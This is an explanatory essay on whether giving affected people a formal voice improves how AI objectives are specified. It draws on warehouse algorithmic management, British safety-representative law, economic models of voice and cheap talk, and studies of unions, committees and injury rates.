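# Does giving affected people a formal voice improve how AI objectives are specified?

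## AI objectives and the rights that make up formal voice

The specification of an AI system is everything that defines what the system should pursue and avoid. Developers, the organisations that build AI systems, write part of it, and deployers, the organisations that put the systems to use, write the rest. Affected people are those who bear the consequences of a system's decisions, whether or not they use it or pay for it. They seldom write any of the specification, although they often know of harms that it leaves out. One proposed remedy is formal voice, a standing right to influence a decision, set out in law, contract or a published procedure.

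Some workers have had rights of this kind over safety since the nineteenth century, and researchers have studied for decades whether those rights reduce injuries. Workplace safety therefore offers the longest record for judging whether similar rights would improve AI objectives.

### Where a specification is set

In many retail warehouses, a logistics system sends each worker instructions through a headset or a speaker on a vest, and the worker lifts the goods from shelf to pallet, as Bláfoss, Aagaard and colleagues (2024) describe in *Association of objectively measured lifting load with low-back pain, stress, and fatigue*. This is an example of algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, monitor or evaluate work. Bowdler, Lahti and colleagues (2026) report in *Algorithmic management and psychosocial risks at work* that it has spread rapidly from platform work to logistics, retail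 and healthcare.

The specification of such a system has four parts: a training target, written rules, thresholds and limits on use.

The training target is the quantity that the developer trains or tunes the system to raise, such as items picked per hour. Some scheduling software optimises a formula without learning from data, and the formula then serves as the target. Denmark's National Research Centre for the Working Environment (NFA) states in its project description *Når chefen er en algoritme* ("When the boss is an algorithm") that the developers built the picking algorithm to maximise productivity and took no account of the working environment.

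Written rules set how the system must behave, even when different behaviour would score better on its target. *When the manager is an algorithm* (Bláfoss, Andersen and colleagues, 2025) outlines one that the same Danish group is testing. Each pallet gets a score between 0 and 1, which is above 0.5 if its goods are heavy and close together and below 0.5 if they are lighter and spread over a longer distance. The software then alternates the two kinds of pallet to keep the average at 0.5. In preliminary simulations, this spread the lifting more evenly between workers without lowering productivity.

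A threshold is the number at which a rule takes effect. In 2021, Amazon's researchers estimated that a worker picking items off shelves could make 1,940 repetitive movements in a ten-hour shift before the risk of lower-back injury rose. The US Senate HELP Committee's majority staff made the estimate public in their report *The "Injury-Productivity Trade-off"* (2024). According to The Washington Post's *Senate probe finds Amazon manipulated workplace injury data*, the committee concluded from company documents that Amazon never made this number the threshold for a rule, because of the possible effect on "customer experience".

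Limits on use determine what the deployer may do with the system's output. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Amazon temporarily stopped disciplining workers who missed its speed requirements. Such a pause can change the consequences of low speed without changing how speed is measured. ABC News' *Senate report alleges Amazon rejected warehouse safety recommendations due to productivity concerns* reports that an internal study linked the pause, and a separate policy of more time off, to lower injury risk. The study team asked Amazon to make both permanent, but the company's leaders refused.

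Different organizations often control different parts of the specification. A software company may choose the target while the warehouse sets the speed requirement and the disciplinary policy. Workers who can comment on discipline but not on the picking formula have a say over only part of the specification, which may not be the part that harms them.

### Proxy objectives and constraints

Items picked per hour is a proxy objective, a measurable target that stands in for what people want but can diverge from it. Warehouse managers presumably want orders filled by people who will be fit to work the next day, but the target covers only the orders. Suppose one worker lifts 5,500 kg in a day and a colleague lifts 400 kg. If an even split would fill the same orders in the same time, the even and uneven schedules score the same, so the target gives the software no basis for choosing between them.

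The difference may matter to the workers. Bláfoss and colleagues followed 85 Danish warehouse workers for 21 days, asked them about back pain before and after work, and matched the answers to company records of how much each person had lifted. The workers lifted an average of 1,667 kg a day, with a maximum of just under 10,000 kg. After days of 5,000 kg or more, they rated their back pain 1.26 points higher on a ten-point scale than after days below 500 kg (95% confidence interval 0.48 to 2.03), and some of the difference remained the next morning. This association in a small group does not prove that the lifting caused the pain. The study also shows that the warehouses already held the data needed for a limit on lifting.

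Such a limit is a constraint if the system must respect it no matter how much breaking it would help meet the target. Let $T(x)$ be the output of a schedule $x$, let $L_i(x)$ be the kilos that worker $i$ lifts under it, and let $c$ be a daily cap. A constrained system maximises $T(x)$ subject to $L_i(x) \le c$ for every worker. A system with only a penalty maximises $T(x) - \lambda E(x)$, where $E(x)$ is the total lifted above the cap and $\lambda$ is the penalty per excess kilo, so it will still choose a schedule that overloads somebody if the extra output outweighs the penalty.

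None of this determines the value of $c$. In *Physical and psychosocial work environmental risk factors of low-back pain*, the protocol for the Danish study, the researchers hoped their data might reveal a maximum daily threshold, but the results show no obvious one. Compared with days under 500 kg, pain was 0.59 points higher at 500 to 1,999 kg, 0.98 higher at 2,000 to 3,499 kg and 0.93 higher at 3,500 to 4,999 kg.

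If the two workers share the load, they lift 2,950 kg each, and a naive reading of these averages gives each of them 0.98 extra points of pain, or 1.96 in total. Under the lopsided schedule, one has 1.26 extra points and the other has none. Sharing the load therefore reduces the worse-off worker's pain but raises the total. This is a crude use of observational averages, and the researchers themselves suggest a more equal distribution. But it shows that setting a cap involves a judgement about whose pain counts and how, which can't be based on the lifting records alone.

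It is less certain how much algorithmic management harms workers in general. Nilsson, Bodin and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic management is associated with psychological distress, musculoskeletal pain, and occupational accidents*, surveyed 978 Swedish logistics workers. Accidents that led to sick leave were about twice as common among those with the most algorithmic management as among those with little or none (prevalence ratio 1.92, 95% confidence interval 1.22 to 3.01). The team recruited mainly through social media advertisements and surveyed people only once. The pattern across health problems was also less consistent for warehouse workers than for drivers.

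### The rights of safety representatives

The modern British version of formal voice at work goes back to a committee of inquiry under Lord Robens, then chairman of the National Coal Board. The committee's report, *Safety and Health at Work* (Robens and colleagues, 1972), concluded that outside inspectors enforcing detailed rules could improve safety only so far, and that industry needed to regulate itself with more involvement from workers. There was a precedent in coal mining, where workers had had a statutory right since 1872 to appoint representatives to inspect the mines. The trade unions wanted the law to guarantee safety representatives and committees everywhere. The employers' confederation replied that the law could not compel the two sides to cooperate.

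The committee took a middle position. It recommended a general duty on employers to consult, but thought that compulsory representatives and committees might be "rather too rigid". It also held that there was no legitimate scope for bargaining over safety, because managers and workers share more of an interest in it than in most other matters. Critics have disputed that claim of shared interest ever since.

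Parliament then passed its general safety statute in 1974, and *The Safety Representatives and Safety Committees Regulations 1977* gave the unions much of what they had asked for. In *Reflections on Robens*, Ashton (2022) cites the historian Chris Sirrs's view that this was one of the few significant departures from the committee's advice.

A safety representative is a worker whom colleagues or a union choose to act for them on health and safety. Under the 1977 regulations, a trade union that the employer recognises appoints representatives from among the employees, choosing people with two years' experience of the job or similar work where practicable. This leaves out many workers. Walters, Nichols and colleagues (2005, *The role and effectiveness of safety representatives*) pointed out that only about seven million of some 21 million British workers belonged to a union. The International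 Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, recommends election by fellow workers instead.

Four rights matter most for the comparison with AI.

- **Information.** The employer must give representatives the information within its knowledge that they need for their functions. There are exceptions, among them personal data and facts whose disclosure would seriously damage the business for reasons other than their effect on health and safety. Where a software vendor keeps the details of an algorithm to itself, the words "within the employer's knowledge" could matter a good deal.
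- **Consultation.** This is a duty to hear people before deciding, without a duty to follow them. The employer must consult "in good time", and a later amendment extends the duty to the health and safety consequences of new technologies, including the planning stage. Walters and colleagues read the legal idea as two-way communication with an implication that action will follow.
- **Inspection.** Representatives may inspect the workplace every three months, and sooner after an accident or a substantial change in working conditions. The regulations give new machinery as an example of such a change. Whether a new version of a picking algorithm would qualify is open to argument.
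- **Stopping work.** A stop right is a right to refuse or halt an activity believed dangerous until someone has examined it. The 1977 regulations contain no such power.

The International Labour Organization's *Convention concerning Occupational Safety and Health and the Working Environment* (1981), known as Convention 155, covers workers who leave a situation they reasonably believe presents an imminent and serious danger to life or health. Countries that ratify it must protect these workers from "undue consequences", and employers may not order them back while the danger lasts. The convention also requires arrangements for informing and consulting workers' representatives, who must not disclose commercial secrets. It does not grant co-determination, a right under which a decision cannot take effect unless the representatives agree or a ruling replaces their agreement.

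Much of this activity takes place in a joint committee, a standing body of worker and management members that deals with health and safety. In Britain, two representatives can require the employer to set one up within three months. According to Boudreau's *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law*, 117 countries had legislation on such committees by 2015. More recent ILO figures, cited in the newsletter of the employers' organisation IOE, show that 73 per cent of member states provide for joint committees and 68 per cent protect workers who leave dangerous situations.

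### What would count as a better specification

Robens and colleagues supported worker involvement, although they accepted that nobody could credibly measure its direct effect on safety. Anyone who proposes the same rights for people affected by AI faces the same problem, and "better" specification of AI objectives could mean several things.

The plainest improvement is fewer harms, such as fewer injured backs for the same number of orders. A specification process can also improve by revealing harms earlier, for example in the first week of a new picking system instead of after a year of sick leave. It can add a missing constraint, such as the lifting cap, although a new constraint is a gain only if it prevents something worth preventing. Finally, the specification can come closer to what affected people endorse after reflection.

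When Bláfoss and colleagues held focus groups in the Danish warehouses, workers liked the fairer algorithm but worried about keeping up their performance figures. They also disagreed with the researchers about whether to judge a pallet as good or bad by performance figures or by physical strain. People whose employer judges them by a proxy objective may come to see the work through it. If so, a quick poll would partly reproduce the target that the consultation was supposed to correct. The workers may also have understood the job better than the researchers did.

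Injuries have the advantage of being countable, but the counts need careful interpretation. Boudreau notes that a stronger committee may make workers more willing to report injuries, so an employer's recorded injuries can rise while the workplace gets safer. The parties may also disagree about what the numbers mean. Amazon rejects the Senate report's main premise as "fundamentally flawed" and argues that its injury record does not fit that premise.

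Many harms from AI are not recorded in any register, and people disagree about whether they are harms. A scheduler that removes every idle minute may seem efficient to a manager and degrading to a picker. A chatbot that declines to discuss a drug dose protects one user and fails another who needed the answer. A fall in the number of harms is a poor measure of improvement in such cases until somebody has settled what to count. Much of the assessment then depends on reflective endorsement, which is harder to measure.

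Another argument for giving people a voice is about legitimacy, or who is entitled to a say, and does not depend on any of these results. A literature review by WorkSafe New Zealand, the country's workplace safety regulator, distinguishes the ethical case for participation from the case based on fewer injuries and better business. The ethical case is that those who bear the brunt of a hazard should take part in dealing with it, and that democratic participation is good in itself.

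A legitimate process does not guarantee a good outcome, nor is it always needed for one. An employer could hire ergonomists to read the lifting records and set a sensible cap, which might prevent many back injuries without giving the pickers a voice. Or the pickers could elect representatives in a well-run vote, and the representatives could trade the cap away for a bonus. Workers may accept that result because they trust the process, but their acceptance is not evidence that the new specification protects them better than the old one.

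## Why voice could improve an objective, and why it could fail to

If an ergonomist can set a lifting cap from the records alone, involving the pickers will improve the cap only if it adds something the ergonomist and the employer lack. Economists have proposed that it could add information, bargaining power over safety, or cooperation between workers and managers. Boudreau traces these ideas to separate lines of work in economics and tested for all three in a trial of safety committees in Bangladeshi clothing factories.

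### Information, bargaining power and cooperation

People who dislike how an organisation treats them can leave or complain. Hirschman (1980), in a paper that revisits the 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* and shares its title, calls leaving "exit" and complaining "voice", and compares what a manager can learn from each. A resignation shows at most that somebody was unhappy, whereas a worker who complains can name the aisle, the shift and the pallet. Managers may not learn even that much from resignations, because workers could move between equally punishing warehouses in the way Hirschman describes customers switching back and forth between equally poor suppliers, with each supplier gaining new customers as fast as it loses old ones.

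Hirschman argues that voice is most useful when the producer does not yet know how to do the job well. For example, parents wanted day care for small children before anyone had clear quality standards for it. Providers needed detailed feedback, which they could not get from parents who left without saying why. Scheduling software in its first months of use in a warehouse seems to be a similar case.

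An employer may also know about a hazard but leave it alone because fixing it would cost the business more than the injuries do. Workers then need a way to make inaction expensive. Boudreau credits the economist W. Kip Viscusi, writing in 1980, with the idea that formal voice gives workers more bargaining power over safety. *Hazard Pay in Unsafe Jobs* describes related work in which Viscusi argued that workers can put similar pressure on employers by quitting. Workers are more likely to quit a job that is more dangerous than they expected, and because replacements cost money to hire and train, management responds by improving conditions or raising pay. But this works only if the workers can find safer jobs. Job applicants screened by software have even less chance of escaping it by going elsewhere.

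Exit also gives some workers more influence than others. *The Two Faces of Unionism* (Freeman and Medoff, 1979) argues that a firm without a union responds mainly to the "marginal" worker, who is close to leaving and usually young and mobile. The firm can largely ignore older workers whose skills and rights would not transfer to another employer. A union has to weigh the preferences of all its members. This difference could matter a good deal for a back injury that builds up over ten years of lifting, because the workers who stay long enough to get it are the least likely to quit.

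Cooperation is the vaguest of the three channels. Freeman and Medoff suggest that workers under union rules feel less rivalry and so teach each other more, that unions can explain changes in routine to their members, and that managers who face union demands look harder for improvements. They collected estimates of how unions affect output per worker. In American manufacturing, unions were estimated to raise it by 20 to 25 per cent. In underground coal mining, the estimated effect went from an increase of 25 to 30 per cent in 1965 to a decrease of 20 to 25 per cent in 1975, as relations between the union and the mine operators deteriorated. Freeman and Medoff warn that all these studies have statistical problems, and the studies measure output, not safety. But the reversal in coal suggests that a voice institution does not create cooperation by itself.

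### Why people keep quiet about hazards

None of these channels works if workers do not mention the hazard. Suppose that repairing a loading ramp would be worth £50 to each of 40 workers, or £2,000 in total, and that the risk of reprisal is equivalent to a £200 loss for whoever complains. The group would gain from a complaint, but the worker who made it would be £150 worse off.

Freeman and Medoff treat workplace safety as a public good, since a safer ramp benefits everyone who uses it, including those who kept quiet. Each worker is therefore tempted to leave the protest to someone else. Hirschman adds that people who seem apathetic may care considerably but expect someone else to make the effort. Whoever does protest bears the risk alone, because the employer can dismiss them. Boudreau cites a 2008 study by Morantz and Mas, which found that workers report fewer injuries when punishment for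 reporting becomes more likely.

A safety representative can change this calculation. Forty workers can pass their complaints to one person whose role is to raise them, and the law can protect that person from dismissal. Freeman and Medoff point out that American courts interpreted the law as protecting workers from retaliation when they acted together, but not when one acted alone.

People sometimes speak up even when doing so is a burden. Hirschman observes that taking part in a public cause can itself feel like a benefit, and he expects this to happen more with health and safety than with matters of taste. For example, customers stop buying a bland food product but protest against a dangerous one. Such protests come in bursts, however, and a system retuned every few weeks needs steadier reporting.

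### How much power an employer will give away

*An Economic Analysis of Works Councils* (Freeman and Lazear, 1995) explains why employers often won't introduce voice unless the law requires it, even if it has these benefits. A works council is an elected body of employees with legal rights to information, consultation and, on some matters, consent.

Let $x$ be the council's power and $R(x)$ the joint gain that the firm and its workers produce together. A council with a little power improves decisions, so $R$ rises at first. With too much power in the council, management loses control over decisions and $R$ falls. Let $\tau(x)$ be the workers' share of the joint gain, which always rises with their power. The firm keeps $[1-\tau(x)]R(x)$, and this is largest where

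$R'(x) = \dfrac{\tau'(x)R(x)}{1-\tau(x)}$.

The right-hand side is positive, so the joint gain is still rising at the level of power the firm would choose. Workers want to maximise $\tau(x)R(x)$, which requires $R'(x) = -\tau'(x)R(x)/\tau(x)$. Here $R'(x)$ is negative, so workers would choose more power than the level that maximises the joint gain. Some invented figures illustrate this.

| Council's power | Joint gain | Workers' share | Firm receives | Workers receive |
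|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 20% | 80 | 20 |
| Slight | 110 | 25% | 82.5 | 27.5 |
| Moderate | 120 | 40% | 72 | 48 |
| Strong | 110 | 50% | 55 | 55 |

The firm prefers a slight council and the workers prefer a strong one, although a moderate one produces the largest joint gain. Suppose elections and meetings cost 4, taken from the joint gain. With a slight council, the firm would get 75 per cent of 106, or 79.5, which is less than the 80 it gets with no council. The firm therefore sets up no council, even though a moderate one would still raise the joint gain from 100 to 116.

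Freeman and Lazear use this reasoning to explain what happened to the councils that American firms set up voluntarily in the 1920s. At their peak, these councils covered about 10 per cent of workers in manufacturing, mining, transport and public utilities. They could consult but could not see the company's financial records. When business worsened, many firms withdrew the councils' limited powers and cut wages and jobs, and most firms later abandoned the councils. Boudreau reports a similar worry among factory owners in Bangladesh, who feared that giving workers more power over safety would eventually raise wages too. An AI company that designs its own user panel has the same reason to keep the panel weak, at least where stronger input would reduce its revenue.

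The argument depends on power being the only thing the two sides can adjust. If they could fix their shares in advance, both would want the council that produced the largest total. Freeman and Lazear think this helps explain why councils are common in countries that settle most pay outside the individual firm. A government that knew $R(x)$ could write the best amount of power into law. They suggest that, without that knowledge, some average of what the two sides want would be a step towards that amount.

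### What information, consultation and consent each add

Freeman and Lazear use separate models for separate rights. In their model of the right to information, a firm wants its employees to work fast. In good times it makes a profit whether they work fast or at a normal pace, but in bad times it survives only if they work fast. Workers prefer the normal pace but would rather work fast than lose their jobs. The firm therefore benefits from claiming that times are bad even when they are good, so workers have little reason to believe that claim.

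Suppose a worker values a normal pace at 10, a fast pace at 6 and losing the job at 2. If workers cannot tell good times from bad, they should insist on the normal pace whenever the probability of good times exceeds $p^* = (6-2)/(10-2) = 0.5$. If that probability is 0.8, they insist and receive 8.4 on average, but the firm closes when times are bad. If a council can inspect the accounts, the workers speed up only in bad times, their average rises to 9.2 and the firm survives.

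A firm would gain from opening its books in a crisis, but workers could then take closed books at other times as a sign of prosperity, and the firm would lose the chance to demand a fast pace in good years. Freeman and Lazear conclude that firms will disclose less than is socially desirable, which is the case for making disclosure a legal duty.

Managers also need information from workers, who may have reasons to withhold it. A worker who admits to valuing a fringe benefit enough to take a large pay cut for it invites the employer to offer a lower wage. Freeman and Lazear note that workers may also conceal better ways of doing a job, for fear that the firm will cut piece rates or speed up the line. They argue that a council can improve the flow of information if it gives workers some control over how the firm uses what they share. A picker who knows a shortcut would want some assurance that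 the software will not raise the minimum speed to match.

Consultation can produce a solution that neither side would have found alone. Freeman and Lazear compare it to a huddle in American football, with thirty seconds left and a team that needs a touchdown. The players can stop to plan one pass, which succeeds with probability $q$, or use the time for $1+j$ unplanned attempts. Let $g$ be the probability that passer and receiver guess correctly about each other's handedness. An unplanned attempt succeeds with probability $q'$ if they do and $r$ if they don't. With the symbols slightly changed from the original, the huddle is worthwhile when

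$q > g\,[1-(1-q')^{1+j}] + (1-g)\,[1-(1-r)^{1+j}]$.

If $q$, $q'$ and $r$ are equal, the players have nothing useful to tell each other and the huddle only wastes time. If they always guess correctly but would think of a better play together, a modest improvement can be enough to justify the huddle. With $j=1$ and $q'=0.29$, two unplanned attempts succeed with probability just under 0.5, so one planned attempt at 0.5 is slightly better. In interviews by Freeman and Joel Rogers, nearly every manager named delay as a major drawback of consultation. But one company told its council how much it had to save to keep an engineering facility open, and the workers came up with savings that management had thought infeasible.

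A right of consent, or co-determination, goes further than either. Freeman and Lazear make the case for it mainly through job security, and without a formal model. Workers who expect to stay have more reason to learn skills useful only at that firm and to make concessions that help it invest. The drawback is that a council can use a veto on one subject to bargain over others. Managers in Germany described councils that traded their right to co-determine holiday dates for better pay or benefits. A council with a veto over picking speeds could do the same.

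Any of these rights may fail because representatives misjudge what their colleagues want, and affected people often disagree. If 60 per cent of a workforce prefers one option, three randomly chosen councillors who vote their own preferences will pick the other option about 35 per cent of the time, and five will do so about 32 per cent of the time. With an 80 per cent majority, the error falls to about 10 per cent for three councillors and 6 per cent for five.

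### Why reports lose content as interests diverge

People who are given a formal voice can still misstate what they know or want. Economists call a message cheap talk when it affects the sender and the listener only through the listener's response. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives the example of Sally, a job applicant who knows her own ability when the employer does not. If Sally would be unhappy in a job that did not suit her, she has no reason to lie, and the employer can believe her. But if she wants the better-paid job in any case, she will always claim high ability, and the employer will learn nothing from her claim.

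*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes the cases between these extremes. A sender who knows a number, such as the severity of a hazard, sends a message to a receiver, who then chooses an action that affects them both. In equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone, the sender divides the possible values into intervals and reveals only which interval contains the true one. Under some further assumptions, the receiver does better on average as the two sides' preferences become more similar.

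Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4* of an MIT game theory course, gives a version that can be solved by hand. The severity $\theta$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The employer wants a precaution of exactly $\theta$, and the workers want $\theta + b$. Each side's loss is the squared distance between the actual precaution and the one it wants. The boundaries between the intervals then satisfy $\theta_{n+1} = 2\theta_n - \theta_{n-1} + 4b$, so each interval is longer than the last by $4b$.

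With $b = 0.1$, workers can convey at most two messages, "mild" for a severity below 0.3 and "serious" for anything above it. The employer responds with the midpoints, 0.15 and 0.65. At a severity of exactly 0.3, the workers want 0.4, which is equally far from both, so they have no reason to shift the boundary. If $b$ falls to 0.05, they can convey three levels. If it rises to 0.25 or more, they cannot convey anything.

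The employer in this model knows $b$ and discounts the workers' reports accordingly, so it is never misled on average. The reports are still imprecise, which hurts both the employer and the workers. The workers would do better on average if the employer could believe more precise reports, but they would exaggerate if it did. Farrell and Rabin add that real people seem to lie less than the theory implies, so the theory may overstate the problem among colleagues who deal with each other every day.

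Employers can also ask for a ranking, which a representative may have less reason to distort. Wolitzky describes a seller with two goods who wants to sell one and does not care which. The buyer can trust the seller to say which is better, which raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. By the same logic, a representative who wants every hazard repaired might exaggerate all of them but, if they care equally about each repair, would have little reason to rank them in the wrong order.

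### A choice between three delivery schedules

In an invented example, a delivery company's software must choose one of three schedules. The company's true objective, which no one has written down, is deliveries minus 5 times injuries.

| Schedule | Deliveries | Injuries | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 6 | 70 |
| B | 92 | 2 | 82 |
| C | 72 | 0 | 72 |

Software trained only to maximize deliveries selects A. If the drivers report injuries honestly and the company adds injuries to the training target, the software selects B, and the true value rises by 12.

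Now suppose the drivers prefer C because the work is lighter, and claim that B causes 5 injuries. The company scores B at $92 - 25 = 67$ and chooses C. C's true value is 72, so giving the drivers a voice gained 2 of a possible 12 points. The company still avoided the worst schedule because of the drivers' report, but it also missed the best one.

Honest reports can work even if the drivers' interests differ from the company's. Let $w$ be the number of deliveries a person would give up to avoid one injury. That person values A at $100-6w$, B at $92-2w$ and C at 72, so they prefer B whenever $w$ is between 2 and 10. If drivers care only about deliveries and injuries, they can weigh injuries almost twice as heavily as the company's true objective does and still have no reason to lie. If their $w$ is above 10, they prefer C and may be tempted to exaggerate.

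The lower limit applies to the company. If it bears so little of the cost of an injury that its own $w$ is below 2, it will keep A even when every driver tells the truth. The drivers then need bargaining power, because better information won't change the company's choice. They might win a cap of 2 injuries, and software that still maximises deliveries would then choose B. If they were powerful enough to insist on no injuries, the software would choose C, and the company would again lose 10 points of true value, even though no one had lied.

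Checks on the reports can be fairly crude. A claim of 4 injuries for B would only bring it level with C, so the drivers have to overstate the true figure by at least 3. An accident log accurate to within one injury would expose an overstatement that large. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models of verifiable disclosure, in which people can withhold information but cannot falsify it. Under those conditions, if the drivers had the log and refused to produce it, the company could reasonably suspect that B was safer than they claimed. The drivers could have a similar suspicion about A if the company withheld the log.

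Without a check, the company may stop listening. If it knows that drivers will claim 5 injuries for B no matter what happens, it has no reason to change its estimate when they do. That protects it from false claims, but it will also ignore a true warning on a route where B does cause 5 injuries.

Fear of reprisal distorts the figures in the opposite direction, because drivers leave injuries unreported. Suppose drivers report only a fraction $f$ of injuries on every schedule. The company then scores schedule A at $100-30f$ and schedule B at $92-10f$, so it keeps A if $f$ is below 0.4. Checking the drivers' reports against a log would not reveal the missing injuries if the log also relies on injured drivers to come forward.

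The discussion so far takes the list of schedules as given, but drivers might add to it. Freeman and Lazear imagine a management choosing between red and blue paint for an office when the council suggests green, which suits everyone better. Drivers who know the routes might similarly propose loading the vans in a different order, giving a schedule D with 90 deliveries and no injuries. Its true value would be 90, which is more than the company could get from A, B or C even with perfect information about all three.

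## Do workplaces with safety representatives and committees have fewer injuries?

For some years the British government said that workplaces with union safety representatives and joint committees had fewer injuries than those with no consultation. Its safety strategy of 2000 cited *Unions, Safety Committees and Workplace Injuries* (Reilly, Paci and Holl, 1995) as showing "over 50% fewer injuries", and trade unions and academics relied on the paper too.

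Like most of the evidence on this question, it is observational. Nobody assigned committees to workplaces at random, so workplaces with committees may differ from the rest in other ways that affect injuries.

### The claim that union committees halve injuries

Reilly, Paci and Holl used a 1990 survey of British workplaces that recorded each site's injuries and how it handled safety. No national survey anywhere had recorded both before, according to *The Relation between Arrangements for Health and Safety and Injury Rates* (Nichols, Walters and Tasiran, 2004).

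The researchers sorted 432 private manufacturing plants into eight categories. In one category managers handled safety alone, and in another the workers had a representative but no committee. The other six had joint committees, and were divided by whether the committee dealt only with safety and whether unions chose all, some or none of its employee members. The researchers then estimated an injury rate for each category, adjusting for plant size, industry, region and the make-up of the workforce.

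Nichols and colleagues later tried to reproduce these estimates from the same survey. The table gives both sets of results for four of the categories, in injuries per 1,000 employees a year.

| Who handles safety | Reilly, Paci and Holl | Nichols and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Managers alone | 10.6 | 5.1 |
| Safety committee, unions choose all employee members | 4.9 | 4.5 |
| Safety committee, unions choose some | 7.2 | 4.8 |
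| Safety committee, unions choose none | 5.7 | 4.1 |

The famous figure comes from the fall from 10.6 to 4.9, a drop of 54 per cent. But the original estimates are odd even before any replication. Injury rates were almost as low with committees that had no union-chosen members as with those that had only union-chosen members, and mixed committees had higher rates than either. Only three of the seven joint arrangements had a rate significantly below that of managers alone, and one of those three results rested on 13 plants.

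In 2003 the Health and Safety Commission, which then oversaw British safety policy, also misquoted the study, writing that organisations with union safety committees had injury rates 50 per cent lower "than average". The study's estimate for workplaces with these committees was 4.9 per 1,000, about 8 per cent below the manufacturing average of 5.3.

Earlier, in 1995, the Commission used the study in its cost-benefit analysis of planned rules that would let employers consult workers individually, without a representative. It took the study's estimate of a 33 per cent reduction in injuries at plants with a representative but no committee, and assumed that individual consultation would reduce injuries by about as much. But that estimate was not statistically significant, and those plants had a representative, which the new rules would not require.

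### What survived the replication

Reilly, Paci and Holl had not fully explained how they sorted the plants, so Nichols and colleagues had to reconstruct some of the categories. Their 436 plants closely resembled those in the original study on average characteristics. Even so, the large differences between arrangements disappeared. Safety committees whose employee members were all chosen by unions now had an injury rate only 12 per cent below that of managers alone, a difference that was not statistically significant. Only general-purpose committees with some union-chosen members still had a significantly lower rate, and just 12 plants had such a committee.

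Nichols and colleagues attribute the difference between the original results and the replication to the number of variables. The original analysis used more than 40 variables to explain injuries at about 430 plants, so moving a few plants between categories could change the results a lot. For example, the estimated injury rate in timber and furniture plants was 27.5 per 1,000 in the original and 12 in the replication.

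They then made a simpler comparison of managers alone with any joint arrangement. The injury rate was 3.4 per 1,000 with managers alone and 2.9 with joint arrangements, a difference of about 15 per cent that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.064). In the 1998 survey, which used a broader definition of injury, the rate was 16.3 with managers alone and only 0.7 lower with joint arrangements, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

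Nichols and colleagues found a much larger effect in a further test. Injuries may influence whether a plant has a committee, so they used average pay to help predict which plants in the 1998 data would have joint arrangements, then related injuries to that prediction. The estimated injury rates were 26 per 1,000 with joint arrangements and 36 without. This method is reliable only if pay has no other connection with injuries, which is doubtful because employers may pay more for dangerous work.

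Nichols and colleagues conclude that safety "should not be left to management alone", but that the data cannot show which arrangement works best. Even the first conclusion rests on one result that narrowly missed statistical significance, one null result, and one significant result that depends on the role of pay. Other researchers who analysed the 1998 survey disagreed with each other. Hillage and colleagues found higher injury rates under committees with no union-chosen members than under managers alone, while Fenn and Ashby concluded that unions and joint arrangements raised the number of reported injuries and illnesses.

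### Dangerous workplaces and well-run firms

Workers in dangerous jobs have more reason to join a union. Suppose a union at a foundry cuts injuries from 20 to 15 per 1,000 workers, while an office without a union has 5. A simple comparison would make the union workplace look three times as dangerous, even though the union prevented a quarter of the foundry's injuries. Researchers can adjust for industry, but some foundries are more dangerous than others, and unions may be more common in the dangerous ones.

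Litwin (2000), in *Trade Unions and Industrial Injury in Great Britain*, tried to separate the effect of unions on injuries from their tendency to organise in dangerous workplaces. Using the 1998 survey for all industries, Litwin looked at whether a workplace had any injuries in the past year, and then at the injury rate in the 639 workplaces that had at least one. Workplaces with a recognised union were 8 percentage points more likely to have had an injury, but among workplaces with injuries, the rate was about 22 per cent lower in those with a union. Litwin concluded that unions tend to organise in accident-prone workplaces and then make them safer. Joint committees showed the same pattern, but their effect on injury rates was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

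Differences in workplace size could explain part of this. Suppose each worker at two factories has a 5 in 1,000 risk of injury a year. A factory with 1,000 workers will almost certainly have an injury every year, and its rate in years with injuries will average about 5 per 1,000. A factory with 100 workers will have an injury in only about four years out of ten, but its rate in those years will average nearly 13 per 1,000, because even one injury among 100 workers is a rate of 10 per 1,000. If researchers leave out workplaces without injuries, the small factory will look about two and a half times as dangerous as the large one.

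Litwin adjusted for size but put all workplaces with more than 50 employees into one group, and unions tend to organise larger workplaces. Before adjustment, union workplaces had more accidents per workplace (4.9 against 1.5) but a lower accident rate (15.5 against 20.7 per 1,000), so their greater chance of having an accident does not necessarily mean the work was more dangerous. Litwin points out that leaving out injury-free workplaces also biases the results against unions, because it excludes workplaces where a union prevented every injury. It is hard to tell which bias is larger. Nichols and colleagues describe the method as statistically unconventional.

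Good management creates the opposite problem. An employer who voluntarily sets up a committee may also buy better machine guards, train supervisors and fix hazards promptly. The committee would then appear to prevent injuries that the employer would have prevented anyway. This could explain why committees without union-chosen members did so well in the study by Reilly, Paci and Holl. More than half of those plants had no union, and in 1990 only unionised workforces had a legal right to demand a committee, so many of the employers presumably chose to have one.

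Unions are more common in dangerous workplaces, which makes formal voice look less effective than it is. Good management biases the comparison the other way, because well-run workplaces tend to have both safety committees and fewer injuries. There is no reason to expect these biases to cancel out, so a study that finds no difference in injuries does not show that committees have no effect.

### Why union members have more recorded injuries

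There is more evidence on unions than on committees, and much of it seems discouraging. Donado (2013), in *Why Do Unionized Workers Have More Nonfatal Occupational Injuries?*, reviewed 25 studies from several countries and industries. Unions were associated with more nonfatal injuries in 27 of the 32 estimates, and only one estimate showed a statistically significant reduction.

The usual explanation is that union members report more of their injuries. They have more protection from reprisals, and the union may check that the employer keeps proper records. Morantz, in *The Elusive Union Safety Effect*, adds that members could overreport, for example by claiming compensation for an injury that happened at home. The one study Morantz cites that tried to compare overreporting by union members with underreporting in non-union firms found that underreporting was the larger problem.

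Donado tested this explanation with an American survey that had followed the same people since 1979. It asked them in private interviews whether they had been injured at work, so employers could not hide the answers. Between 1988 and 2000, 10.5 per cent of union members reported an injury at a typical interview, compared with 5.5 per cent of other workers. After adjustment for differences in jobs and personal characteristics, members were 57 per cent more likely to report an injury. When Donado compared each person's years in a union with their years outside one, which removes any lasting differences between people, the gap fell to 34 per cent.

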